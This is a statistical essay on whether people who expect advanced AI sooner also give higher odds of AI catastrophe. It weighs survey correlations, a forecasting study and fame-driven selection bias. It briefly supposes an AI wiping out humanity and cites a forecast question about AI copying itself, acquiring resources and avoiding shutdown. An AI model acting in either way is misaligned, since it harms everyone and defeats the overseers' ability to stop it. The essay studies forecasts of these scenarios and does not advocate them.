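These views lead to very different conclusions about danger. An AI that wanted to be rid of humanity would need to kill everyone and keep itself running afterwards. It could do both if it could invent a suitable plague and build self-replicating machines within months, but it is unlikely to manage either for a very long time if it speeds up engineering by only a few per cent. A country with a six-month lead in AI could impose its will on the others if AI let it do centuries of weapons research in that time, but it could hardly do so with only seven months' worth. A person who expects AGI in 2028 and ordinary progress afterwards therefore has little reason to expect either disaster this century.

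People do disagree about such milestones. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss "self-sufficient" AI, which would run its own factories, mines and robots without any human labour or thought. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it might never happen. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, says the project's biggest disagreement with a rival group, who regard AI as a normal technology, is over whether AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and end up far more capable. Both examples support Cotra's claim that people disagree about the second date, but they don't show that the date determines how afraid people are.

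Kurzweil, the most famous exception, doesn't fit Cotra's description of a sceptic very well. TIME reports that he expects the "singularity", when people merge with AI and become much more intelligent, around 2045. That is sixteen years after his date for AGI, so he might count as someone who expects a slow takeoff. But he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil* that by 2045 people will be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold", so his calm must come from something other than a belief that AI won't change much.

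### A study of 22 people who disagreed

The best available test of Cotra's argument is an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI took part. The sceptics came from an earlier forecasting tournament, where they had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes that tournament. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, and the organisers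 expected them to give more than 10%. Over eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Neither group's estimate moved much. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

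The forecasts about AI seem to strongly support Cotra. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that "powerful AI", able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work, would exist by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, becoming at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

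The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Even an AI that could do 95% of mental tasks might leave a long tail of important jobs to people, as self-driving cars have. AI would also need physical skill to control resources, and that may take longer to develop than intelligence. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. Cotra attributes much the same views to sceptics, and the participants expressed them before Cotra wrote the post.

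The first pair of forecasts shows that both groups thought powerful AI was likely this century, but it leaves open whether the concerned group expected it decades sooner. Two people could both give a 90% chance by 2100 even if one had a median of 2035 and the other a median of 2070.

Their forecasts of a wider set of disasters give better evidence that timing matters. The set covered AI causing extinction, halving the human population, or reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10. These are the median probabilities for each period:

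| When AI causes one of these disasters | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Medians needn't add up to 100%, but these clearly show that the groups nearly agree about whether AI will eventually do something terrible and disagree about when. The concerned group places almost all of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics place most of it later. The groups therefore look much further apart with a deadline of 2100 than they would with a deadline of 3023.

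However, the two groups agree partly because the definition is wide. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people will misuse AI in ways that make life miserable by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2%. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%. The similar totals may therefore cover rather different futures.

Other results fit Cotra's argument less well. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "transformative" growth, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. This is close to her idea of AI transforming the physical world, and the groups were again far apart, with medians of 43% and 2% and no overlap. But the participants also estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if such growth happened. If an early transformation is what frightens people, most of them should have raised their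 estimates. Ten did, eight lowered them and four made no change. In the concerned group, six of the eleven lowered theirs.

That result is awkward for Cotra, but the damage is limited because most participants seem to have treated the growth as evidence about what kind of world they were in, and not only about when the transformation would happen. One concerned participant reasoned that if humanity had lived through a year of such growth, very powerful AI must already exist and hadn't killed everyone, which was good news. To isolate the effect of the date, a survey would have to ask about an early transformation without implying that it had gone well.

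One participant, given the alias Xander in the study, did say that shorter timelines would raise their estimate. The question was what participants would think if, by 2030, the evaluation organisation METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Xander started from 35% and added ten percentage points "for shorter timelines". Another participant agreed that the finding would shorten timelines, but thought it might also prompt better policies, and didn't know how the two would balance out.

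The METR question was also the best short-term question the study found for narrowing the disagreement between the groups. For the median pair of opponents, one at 0.2% and the other at 22.9%, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the pair's estimates would move further apart. The gap shrinks on average because METR is more likely not to find them, in which case the more worried person would lower their estimate a little.

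The 5% figure measures how much learning the answer to one question by 2030 would reduce the disagreement on average, not how much of the disagreement expectations about AI explain. An answer that both sides already expect can't change their minds much, so the figure could be small even if those expectations explain much more. The figure does count against the idea that the groups differ mainly over what AI will be able to do in the next few years, but not against Cotra's argument, which concerns what happens after that.

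Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI far surpasses people as one of several main causes of the disagreement, along with how often AI would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Someone could change their date for displacement from 2450 to 2045 and still disagree with the concerned group about the other three.

### What choosing people by their fears leaves out

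The organisers chose participants for their risk estimates and deliberately left out most people in the middle. The study shows that two groups with very different risk estimates also expected AI to displace humans at very different dates, but it can't show how strongly the two are related among AI researchers or the public. Leaving out the middle can make the relationship look stronger than it is in the whole population, just as height would look like a better guide to shoe size if you measured only very tall and very short people.

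The sceptic group also can't show how common exceptions are. Someone who expected displacement by 2045 and saw almost no risk could have joined, but the group had only eleven places, mostly filled by superforecasters, so it might easily have missed a fairly common type of person.

The groups also differed in background and in how they reasoned. One was mainly professional-quality forecasters, and the other was mainly people who work on AI or think about it a great deal. The concerned participants trusted long theoretical arguments more, while the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the sceptics could point out that nothing like this had ever happened, while the concerned group had to explain why the future would differ from the past. A habit of relying on precedent could lead someone to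 both a late AI timeline and a low risk estimate, even if the timeline had no effect on the risk estimate.

Selecting the concerned group was sound for one purpose, Levy's test of whether an early date is *necessary* for fear, but that test requires all eleven dates, not just the median. With a median of 2045, several members could have expected AI to displace humans in 2150 and been frightened anyway.

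### Moving the milestone

A more general weakness of Cotra's argument is that a defender of the causal account could use it against any exception. Suppose someone who is calm about AI expects AGI in 2029. The defender asks when AI will far surpass people. If the answer is 2035, the defender asks when AI will run the world's factories, and then when it could defeat humanity. Eventually every calm person will name a distant date or say "never", because that is more or less what it means to be calm about AI. At that point the timeline only restates the risk estimate, so the two are bound to agree.

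The question about displacement is close to a question about catastrophe, but the two aren't the same, because some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad. Someone who considers it a disaster and dates it to 2450, however, has already come close to giving a low risk for 2100. The 405-year gap is therefore weaker evidence about timelines than it first appears. The gap over economic growth is more useful, since someone can forecast 15% growth without saying who is in control.

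People can also expect slow change because they feel safe. The median sceptic saw a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of coordinated decisions, cost or some other reason. The concerned group's median was 4%. A person who trusts society to hold back dangerous technology will expect AI to spread slowly and do less harm. In that case, confidence about safety produces the late date, which is the reverse of the causal account.

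Cotra didn't invent the second milestone to explain away inconvenient optimists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed in a 2014 book, and in 2018 Christiano proposed measuring it by economic output. Cotra also has a good reason to look past the word "AGI" if people now use it for weaker systems than they once did. But when someone corrects for a change in meaning after seeing the case, an honest correction looks the same as a convenient one.

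Anyone testing the causal account should write down one milestone, and the range of dates that will count as early, before learning anyone's risk estimate. The milestone's wording shouldn't mention harm or control over people. Cotra's question about how many years of technical progress AI would produce in one year meets this standard, and so does 15% economic growth. Self-sufficient AI is a little closer to the danger itself, since an AI that still needs people has a reason to keep them alive.

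The same milestone must then apply to everyone, including the people who seem to support the account. If the milestone is AGI, Kurzweil has an early date, whatever he expects in 2045. A defender of the account can instead use the transformation of the physical world, but must then also ask when the people who fear AI expect that transformation. Some of those who expect AGI by 2030 and fear it may expect a slow transformation, which would make them exceptions too.

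## How many exceptions a real link would leave

Using the same milestone for everyone's timeline will turn up exceptions of both kinds. Those exceptions alone don't rule out the link, because even a strong link leaves plenty of them. A stronger link leaves fewer.

### The measured link

The safety leaders' correlation of −0.25 is the most direct measurement so far. It covers the 59 attendees who agreed to share their February 2026 answers publicly. For half of them, the year by which AGI was as likely as not to arrive fell between 2031 and 2036. Their estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 were much more spread out. The median was 25%, the middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

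With only 59 people, the correlation is uncertain. If they were a random sample of a larger group, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.48 to +0.01. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate link, and just barely with no link.

But the 59 were not a random sample, as several readers complained in comments on the results. One guessed that the circle of people invited accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders. People who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists instead and would be unlikely to attend such a meeting. A third compared the dates with those in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the middle half of respondents put full automation between about 2045 and sometime after 2120. The middle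 half of the safety leaders' dates covered only five years.

The objection that the attendees are too alike is convincing for their dates but less so for their risk estimates, which ranged from 5% to 95%. Still, nobody in the survey gave less than 5%, while the median sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues gave about 0.1% for a somewhat narrower set of outcomes. A narrow range of answers usually weakens a correlation, so the link could well be stronger among AI researchers or the public.

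The measured correlation is probably also weaker because people interpreted the questions differently. One attendee didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, and another wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today. If 30% of the variation in each set of answers came from how people understood the question, a correlation of 0.36 between their real views would appear in the survey as 0.25.

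### Why "too far away to worry about" is not a timeline

In Field's survey, 42% of experts agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about." A single answer covers both how far away AGI is and whether to worry about it, so this result isn't a further measurement of the link between the two.

Two people who both expect AGI in 2060 can give opposite answers. One disagrees with the statement because they think the intervening decades are barely long enough to prepare, while the other agrees because they think the time is ample. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and sees no danger has no good answer, since they think AGI is close but not worth worrying about. If they disagree, their answer is the same as that of someone who is terrified. The responses therefore can't be used to identify short-timeline optimists, who are the people the dispute is about.

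The survey's nine statements follow Yampolskiy's classification of objections to AI safety. This one belongs to the "priority" group, which concerns how much the issue matters compared with others, and Field doesn't present it as a forecast. "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" is in the same group. The two statements overlap in meaning, which would explain part of any correlation between them.

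Field also reports a strong correlation in the survey between how seriously people take the risk and their AGI "timelines", meaning when they think people *should* build AGI. Unsurprisingly, respondents who wanted it soon tended to be less worried. Their answers don't show when they expected AGI, so the correlation isn't evidence for the link.

The averages by profession show that a group can agree more with the "too far away" statement and still be more worried about AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics agreed with it slightly more than industry respondents did (3.18 to 2.93), but agreed less that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.27 to 3.57). Safety researchers disagreed with both statements, with averages of 1.86 and 1.57. Only about one respondent in six worked in industry and one in eleven in safety, and roughly 90% of the people Field emailed never replied, so the small gap between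 industry and academia may be chance.

The safety leaders' answers are another reason to ask about worry and risk separately. Those with dates up to 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people didn't intend. Those with later dates leaned substantially towards putting in fewer. The organisers considered this difference more pronounced than the difference in risk estimates. Anyone who agreed with the "too far away" statement could have meant that the danger was smaller or only that it was less urgent, since a later date can reduce the urgency without reducing the danger.

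### Newer surveys that ask about both

Some recent surveys have asked the same people both questions but published the answers separately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts from 421 people, most of them recruited through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a website about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

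It is tempting to take these figures as support for the link, because here is a group with very early dates and a great deal of fear. But the two totals are compatible with almost any relationship between dates and fear within the group:

- If everyone who expected the machines by 2030 was also worried, the only exceptions were worried people with later dates, who made up 25% of the group.
- If everyone who was calm expected the machines by 2030, exceptions of both kinds made up 75% of the group.

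Epoch AI compares forecasts for tests of AI ability from people whose AI timelines fall before 2030 and people whose timelines fall after it. Those with earlier timelines tended to expect faster progress. The same comparison for risk estimates would narrow the 25%–75% range to a single number.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, has also asked about both. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when panellists, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected most of the panel to agree that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming the panel reaches that agreement before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

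A few weeks later the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

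This fivefold increase is good evidence that experts consider rapid progress more dangerous than slow progress. But it doesn't measure the link, because the experts answered for both scenarios, regardless of which they thought more likely. Someone who considers rapid progress by 2030 absurd can still say that it would bring a 10% risk. To measure the link, the institute would have to check whether panellists who expect AGI sooner also gave higher overall risk estimates. It could probably do this easily, since it has already matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters across two surveys nine months apart.

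The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues would be an even better source, because it was far larger and asked about both subjects. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the survey's response rate at 15%, which is low but well above the 4% of another large survey of AI researchers. Individual answers from the 2022 round also allow a rough check. For now, the published correlation is −0.25 among 59 unusual people, and it is best to work out how many exceptions stronger links would leave too.

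### From a correlation to a count

A simple way to count exceptions is to split the group at its median date and again at its median risk estimate. The exceptions are people with an earlier date than the median and a lower risk estimate, or a later date and a higher risk estimate. Half of the group will be exceptions if dates and risk estimates are unrelated, and nobody will be if earlier dates always go with higher risk estimates.

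For anything in between, there is an exact formula if the two quantities jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to two dimensions:

share of exceptions = 1/2 − arcsin(|r|)/π

Here |r| is the size of the correlation without its sign, and the arcsine is in radians. The formula comes from some simple geometry. Measure everyone's date and risk estimate as distances from the group's averages, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), and count earlier dates as positive. A person's risk estimate is then a mixture of how early their date is and everything else about them:

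risk estimate = r × earliness + √(1 − r²) × everything else

We can plot each person as a point, with the earliness of their date on one axis and everything else that affects their risk estimate on the other. Under the normal assumption, the points form a round cloud, so people are spread equally in every direction from the centre. One line through the centre separates early dates from late ones, and another separates high risk estimates from low ones. The exceptions lie in two opposite wedges between these lines.

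If there is no link, the lines cross at right angles and the two wedges contain half of the people. A stronger link makes the wedges narrower. At a correlation of 0.25, each wedge has an angle of about 75.5 degrees, so together they take up 151 of the circle's 360 degrees, or 42%.

The table gives the result for several correlations. Its last column uses a much stricter test. It gives the share of the people with the earliest quarter of dates who also have the lowest quarter of risk estimates.

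| Size of correlation | Exceptions in the whole group | Variation in risk estimates that dates account for (r²) | People with the earliest dates who are also among the calmest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 6% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 0.6% |

At the safety leaders' correlation, we should expect about 25 of the 59 to be exceptions. Across the confidence interval, the expected number ranges from about 20 to 30. Even at a correlation of 0.8, which would be remarkably high for two opinions about the future, one person in five would be an exception.

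Many of these exceptions would be very mild. A safety leader with a date of 2032 and a risk estimate of 24% would count, since the medians are 2033 and 25%, but would be too close to both to be worth citing in an argument. The last column is a better guide to cases like Kurzweil's. With a correlation of 0.25, about one in seven of the people with the earliest dates would also be among those with the lowest risk estimates, compared with fewer than one in a hundred with a correlation of 0.8.

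The 6% in the r² column can go with a noticeable difference in averages. The safety leaders' risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Under the same normal assumption, the half with earlier dates would give an average risk of about 39% and the half with later dates about 29%. Yet knowing the dates would barely help anyone guess a particular person's estimate, since it would reduce the typical error only from 24 points to 23.

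The 42% is an approximation, because real risk estimates aren't normally distributed. They can't go below zero, and a few people give very high ones. Nine of the 59 safety leaders gave at least 70%. A few people with very early dates and very high estimates could produce most of a correlation of this size, while everyone else split almost evenly between exceptions and non-exceptions. Anyone with the individual answers could count the exceptions directly, but would have to decide how to treat people who gave exactly the median.

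The number of exceptions also depends on where the cut-offs are set. In the researcher survey by Grace and colleagues, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. A 10% cut-off would therefore divide the researchers roughly in half. It would put most of the safety leaders on the high side, so almost none of them could count as short-timeline optimists.

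### What one exception is worth

Suppose you think a correlation of 0.25 and no correlation are equally likely. You ask a random member of the population for their date and their risk estimate, and find that they are an exception. How much should this change your mind about whether the link exists?

The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if the link exists, divided by the probability of the same evidence if it doesn't. Here it is 42% ÷ 50%, or 0.84. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

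1 to 1 × 0.84 = 0.84 to 1

If confidence in the link starts at 50%, one exception should therefore lower it only slightly, to about 46%, and one person who fits the link would raise it only slightly, to about 54%.

A more extreme exception would be stronger evidence against a link. If a randomly chosen person were in both the earliest quarter for dates and the lowest quarter for risk, the ratio would be about 0.62, and your confidence would fall from 50% to 38%. A random exception is also stronger evidence against a strong link than against a modest one. For a claimed correlation of 0.8, an ordinary exception has a ratio of 0.41, which would lower your confidence from 50% to 29%.

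Small pieces of evidence add up when they are independent. Twenty random exceptions in a row would have a combined ratio of 0.84^20, or about 0.03, which would lower your confidence in the link from 50% to 3%. But even without a link, such a run would happen only about once in a million tries, so it would be reason to suspect that the link runs the other way or that the people weren't chosen at random. Twenty colleagues from one company who have spent years discussing AI with each other would not count as twenty independent people.

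Ordinary samples contain both exceptions and people who fit the pattern, and counting the exceptions is a slow way to learn whether the link is real. If it is real and a random sample of 100 people contains exactly the expected 42 exceptions, the evidence would favour the link over no link by less than 4 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 230 people. Using the actual dates and probabilities, instead of only sorting people by the medians, would cut that to about 93, because those values also show how far each person is from the average.

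All of this assumes that you pick the person before you know their views. People who cite famous exceptions choose them because of their views, and exceptions are easy to find whether or not the link exists.

Suppose someone checks ten people for exceptions. They will find at least one 99.9% of the time if there is no link, and 99.6% of the time if the correlation is 0.25. Finding an exception therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.997, which leaves even odds almost unchanged. With a correlation of 0.8, they would still find one about 90% of the time.

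A long list of exceptions has the same weakness. If the safety leaders' correlation held among the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey, more than 1,100 of them would be exceptions. Even with a correlation of 0.8, there would be over 500. A critic could therefore name hundreds of exceptions even if the link were real, and a defender could name even more people who fit it. To learn anything from either list, we would need to know how many people the compiler looked at and how many of them belonged on the other list.

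### The same count from different causes

The formula works whatever the reason for the correlation. Suppose that general pessimism has a correlation of 0.5 with both early dates and high risk estimates, and that nothing else connects the two. Dates and risk estimates will then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 42% of people will be exceptions, but changing only a person's date would not change their risk estimate. The influence could also run from risk estimates to dates, if worried people read more about AI and come to expect it sooner. A survey that found 42% of people to be exceptions would fit these explanations as well as it fits the view that early dates cause high risk estimates.

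## Why well-known voices are not a sample

The people cited in arguments about AI timelines are nearly all famous, and often their views helped make them famous. This causes *selection on visibility*, the bias that arises when the opinions we want to study affect which people we observe. It can hide or reverse a real link between early timelines and high risk estimates, or produce one where none exists.

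### From a career to a quotation

Opinions about AI affect which careers people choose, and not only in AI safety. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and thinks it will go well has a strong reason to join a company building it, while someone who also expects it in 2030 but thinks it will probably kill everyone may refuse to. People who expect AGI late and see no danger in it mostly work on something else. There are many exceptions, including people who are frightened of AI but join AI companies to try to make them more careful.

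Promotion narrows the range of views further. The board of an AI company is unlikely to appoint a chief executive who thinks AGI is fifty years away, and a safety organisation is unlikely to want a director who thinks the danger is imaginary. The leaders of both will therefore tend to expect AGI soon and differ mainly in how much they fear it. Comparing only these leaders would probably understate the link between timelines and catastrophe estimates, as the safety leaders' survey may do.

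Reporters then choose whom to quote, and they need people who return calls, speak clearly and say something memorable. An expert who expects AGI around 2050 and puts the risk at 4% may be sensible, but is unlikely to make headlines.

The last stage of selection happens in the argument about timelines itself, where critics of the link cite people like Kurzweil because they are exceptions to it. A famous person who expected AGI in 2090 and wasn't worried would fit the link, so citing them wouldn't help the critics' case.

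The four stages together can skew the examples even if each is only mildly selective. If people in one group are 1.4 times as likely as people in another to get through each stage, they are nearly four times as likely to become examples.

### Berkson's hospital patients

Medical statisticians have long known about this kind of problem. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, warned that two diseases can look related among hospital patients even if they are unrelated in the general population. The usual example is diabetes and gallbladder inflammation, either of which can put someone in hospital. Patients without diabetes must be there for another reason, which is often gallbladder inflammation. The inflammation is therefore more common among patients without diabetes than among those with it, and a careless researcher might conclude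 that diabetes protects the gallbladder. Correcting the mistake would require data on people outside the hospital who have neither disease.

*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes the same problem in studying whether gallbladder inflammation makes diabetes worse. A study of inpatients would include many people with severe diabetes and healthy gallbladders, many with mild diabetes and inflamed gallbladders, and very few with severe diabetes and inflamed gallbladders. As a result, inflammation would appear to be associated with milder diabetes.

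Hospital admission is a *collider* here, a variable that two other variables both influence. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, give the example of a prestigious school that admits children for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost uncorrelated in the general population but strongly correlated among the pupils. Restricting an analysis to one value of a collider can create, inflate, shrink or reverse a correlation between the two variables. If a person's timeline and risk estimate both affect their chance of becoming famous, fame is a collider too.

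This can happen in real data. Griffith and colleagues discuss a British app that let people report COVID-19 symptoms. App users who took ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely as other users to report symptoms that suggested infection. Among users who had taken a COVID-19 test, the association disappeared or slightly reversed. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the two sets of data included different kinds of people. Patients on blood pressure drugs may pay more attention to their health and so be more likely to use the app, and people with symptoms may be more likely to remember to fill it in.

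### A thousand people, thirty-eight of them famous

Suppose 1,000 people have opinions about AI. They split evenly between short and long timelines, and evenly between high and low risk estimates. In this example, people with unexpected combinations of views are four times as likely to become famous.

| Timeline and risk estimate | People | Chance of fame | Famous people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, high | 350 | 2% | 7 |
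| Short, low | 150 | 8% | 12 |
| Long, high | 150 | 8% | 12 |
| Long, low | 350 | 2% | 7 |

There is a real link in this population. Of the people with short timelines, 70% give a high risk estimate, compared with 30% of those with long timelines. Because each trait splits the population in half, the correlation is easy to work out:

(350 × 350 − 150 × 150) ÷ (500 × 500) = +0.4

Among the famous, only 7 of the 19 people with short timelines give a high estimate, compared with 12 of the 19 with long ones:

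(7 × 7 − 12 × 12) ÷ (19 × 19) = −0.26

Exceptions make up 30% of the population but 63% of the 38 famous people, so someone who knew only the famous people would think that expecting AI soon goes with being calm about it.

Interviewing more famous people wouldn't help. A population of a million with the same proportions would include 38,000 famous people, and the correlation among them would still be −0.26. Comparing the famous with everyone else on timelines and risk estimates separately wouldn't reveal the problem either. Exactly 3.8% of people are famous in each group, whether their timelines are short or long and whether their risk estimates are high or low. The famous therefore have the same mix of timelines and the same mix of risk estimates as everyone else, but the correlation between the two has the opposite sign.

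Now suppose each of the four groups has 250 people, so that timelines and risk estimates are unrelated. This time, the people most likely to become famous are those in the two familiar camps, who are either alarmed because AI is coming soon or relaxed because it isn't. Television producers know what these people will say and can easily book one of each for a debate. If people in the familiar camps have an 8% chance of fame and everyone else has a 2% chance, each familiar camp will have 20 famous members and each of the other two groups will have 5. Among the famous, the correlation between short timelines and high risk estimates is (20 × 20 − 5 × 5) ÷ (25 × 25), or +0.6, although there is none in the population.

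The direction of the bias therefore depends on the rule that determines who becomes famous. Here are four possible rules, each applied to the population with 250 people in every group.

| What brings fame | Short, high | Short, low | Long, high | Long, low | Correlation among the famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unexpected combination | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Belonging to a familiar camp | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 | +0.6 |
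| At least one striking view (a short timeline or a high risk estimate) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | −0.3 |
| Striking views, each of which doubles the chance | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

People tend to become well known for holding at least one striking view, either a short timeline or a high estimate of catastrophe. This leaves out most people with long timelines and low risk estimates, so among well-known voices, short timelines seem to go with lower risk estimates. This is Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated diseases can seem negatively correlated among hospital patients because the hospital admits people who have either one.

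The last rule causes no distortion, even though a frightened person with a short timeline is four times as likely to become famous as a calm person with a long one. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, explain when this happens. Their result uses the odds ratio, which here means the odds of a high risk estimate among people with short timelines, divided by the same odds among people with long ones. Applied to fame, it says:

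odds ratio among the famous = odds ratio in the population × (fame rate for short/high × fame rate for long/low) ÷ (fame rate for short/low × fame rate for long/high)

The odds ratio is 5.4 in the population with a real link. Multiplying it by (2% × 2%) ÷ (8% × 8%), or one sixteenth, gives 0.34 among the famous, which is below 1, so the link is reversed in that group.

The odds ratio stays the same when the four fame rates cancel out, which happens if a short timeline multiplies a person's chance of fame by the same amount whether or not the person is frightened. Fame can therefore depend heavily on both people's timelines and their fears without distorting the link. The link is distorted when a particular combination of the two gets more or less attention than the separate effects of each view would explain.

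This also makes the bias hard to correct. Researchers often give extra weight to the kinds of people a sample is short of, but Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that this doesn't work properly if the weights treat each trait separately. Among the 38 famous people, such weights would all be equal and would change nothing. A proper correction needs the fame rate for each combination of traits, which one can't calculate without knowing the views of people who aren't famous.

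### What gets an expert quoted

Much of the best evidence on how experts become well known comes from politics and climate science, and it shows that the process is far from random. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 experts, including economists, political scientists and intelligence analysts, and checked them against what happened. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, as Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that the consistent difference between better and worse forecasters was fame, and that the more famous experts did worse.

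Well-known voices seem to be unrepresentative partly because of their confidence. In *Expert political judgment*, Tetlock (2006) reports that experts who tended to weigh one side against the other were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less in the limelight (r = 0.28). The correlation with the limelight is modest, accounting for only about 8% of the variation. Tetlock thinks the influence goes both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may be keener on attention.

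In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock imagines a television producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup, while the other lists forces on both sides and expects little change. In his example, the producer picks the expert who predicts the coup. Tetlock adds that people with one big idea can be "doomsters" or "boomsters", and that the media like both.

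If the media prefer confident people, we will hear from many who put the risk from AI at 99% or nearly zero, and few who put it at 10%. If this preference favors confident people equally whatever their combination of views, it will exaggerate an existing link between timelines and catastrophe estimates but can't create one. I suspect, though, that AI doomsters and boomsters both believe AI will soon change everything. If so, the media would feature people with short timelines and opposite views of the risk, and leave out most people with long timelines.

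Holding a rare view can also bring attention. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent contrarians, who reject mainstream climate science, with the 386 most-cited climate scientists. They counted each person's appearances in about 100,000 English-language media articles published up to 2016. The contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49% more than the scientists' 17,530. In thirty mainstream outlets, the two groups were almost level, at 2,482 and 2,463.

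The result depends on which people are compared. Only 224 of the contrarians had published any climate research. Petersen and colleagues compared their coverage in the mainstream outlets with that of the 224 most-cited scientists, and found that the scientists appeared in 2,235 articles and the contrarians in 1,619. But the scientists' papers had received more than seven times as many citations, so the contrarians still got far more coverage than their standing in the field would suggest.

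The study can't show how much a contrarian opinion improves an ordinary researcher's chance of fame. Its contrarians came from lists of conference speakers, report authors and people profiled by a campaigning website, so many were already visible. Petersen and colleagues also point out that contrarians are much scarcer than mainstream scientists, and that journalists looking for balance may therefore return to the same few. If 900 experts hold one view and 100 hold another, and reporters quote both sides equally often, each member of the smaller group is nine times as likely to be quoted.

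A reporter who seeks balance by quoting one worried expert and one calm expert is choosing by risk estimate alone, which leaves the odds ratio between AI timelines and fear unchanged. The reporter distorts that link by seeking a worried expert who thinks AI is close and a calm one who thinks it is far away, or by looking for someone who breaks that pattern.

For AI, the clearest evidence that news coverage is skewed concerns experts' ties to industry. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined news mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most-cited academic AI experts in Britain and the same number in the United States. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions. The 16% of experts with ties to industry received about 65% of the mentions but 18% of the academic citations, and there was no statistically significant relationship between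 citations and mentions.

Technology companies have large press offices, and journalists short of time go back to people who have given them good quotes. Some reporters admitted reusing quotations from other outlets' articles, so one appearance easily leads to more. The Reuters Institute researchers also note that companies hire academics who are already prominent, in which case fame would lead to the industry job rather than result from it.

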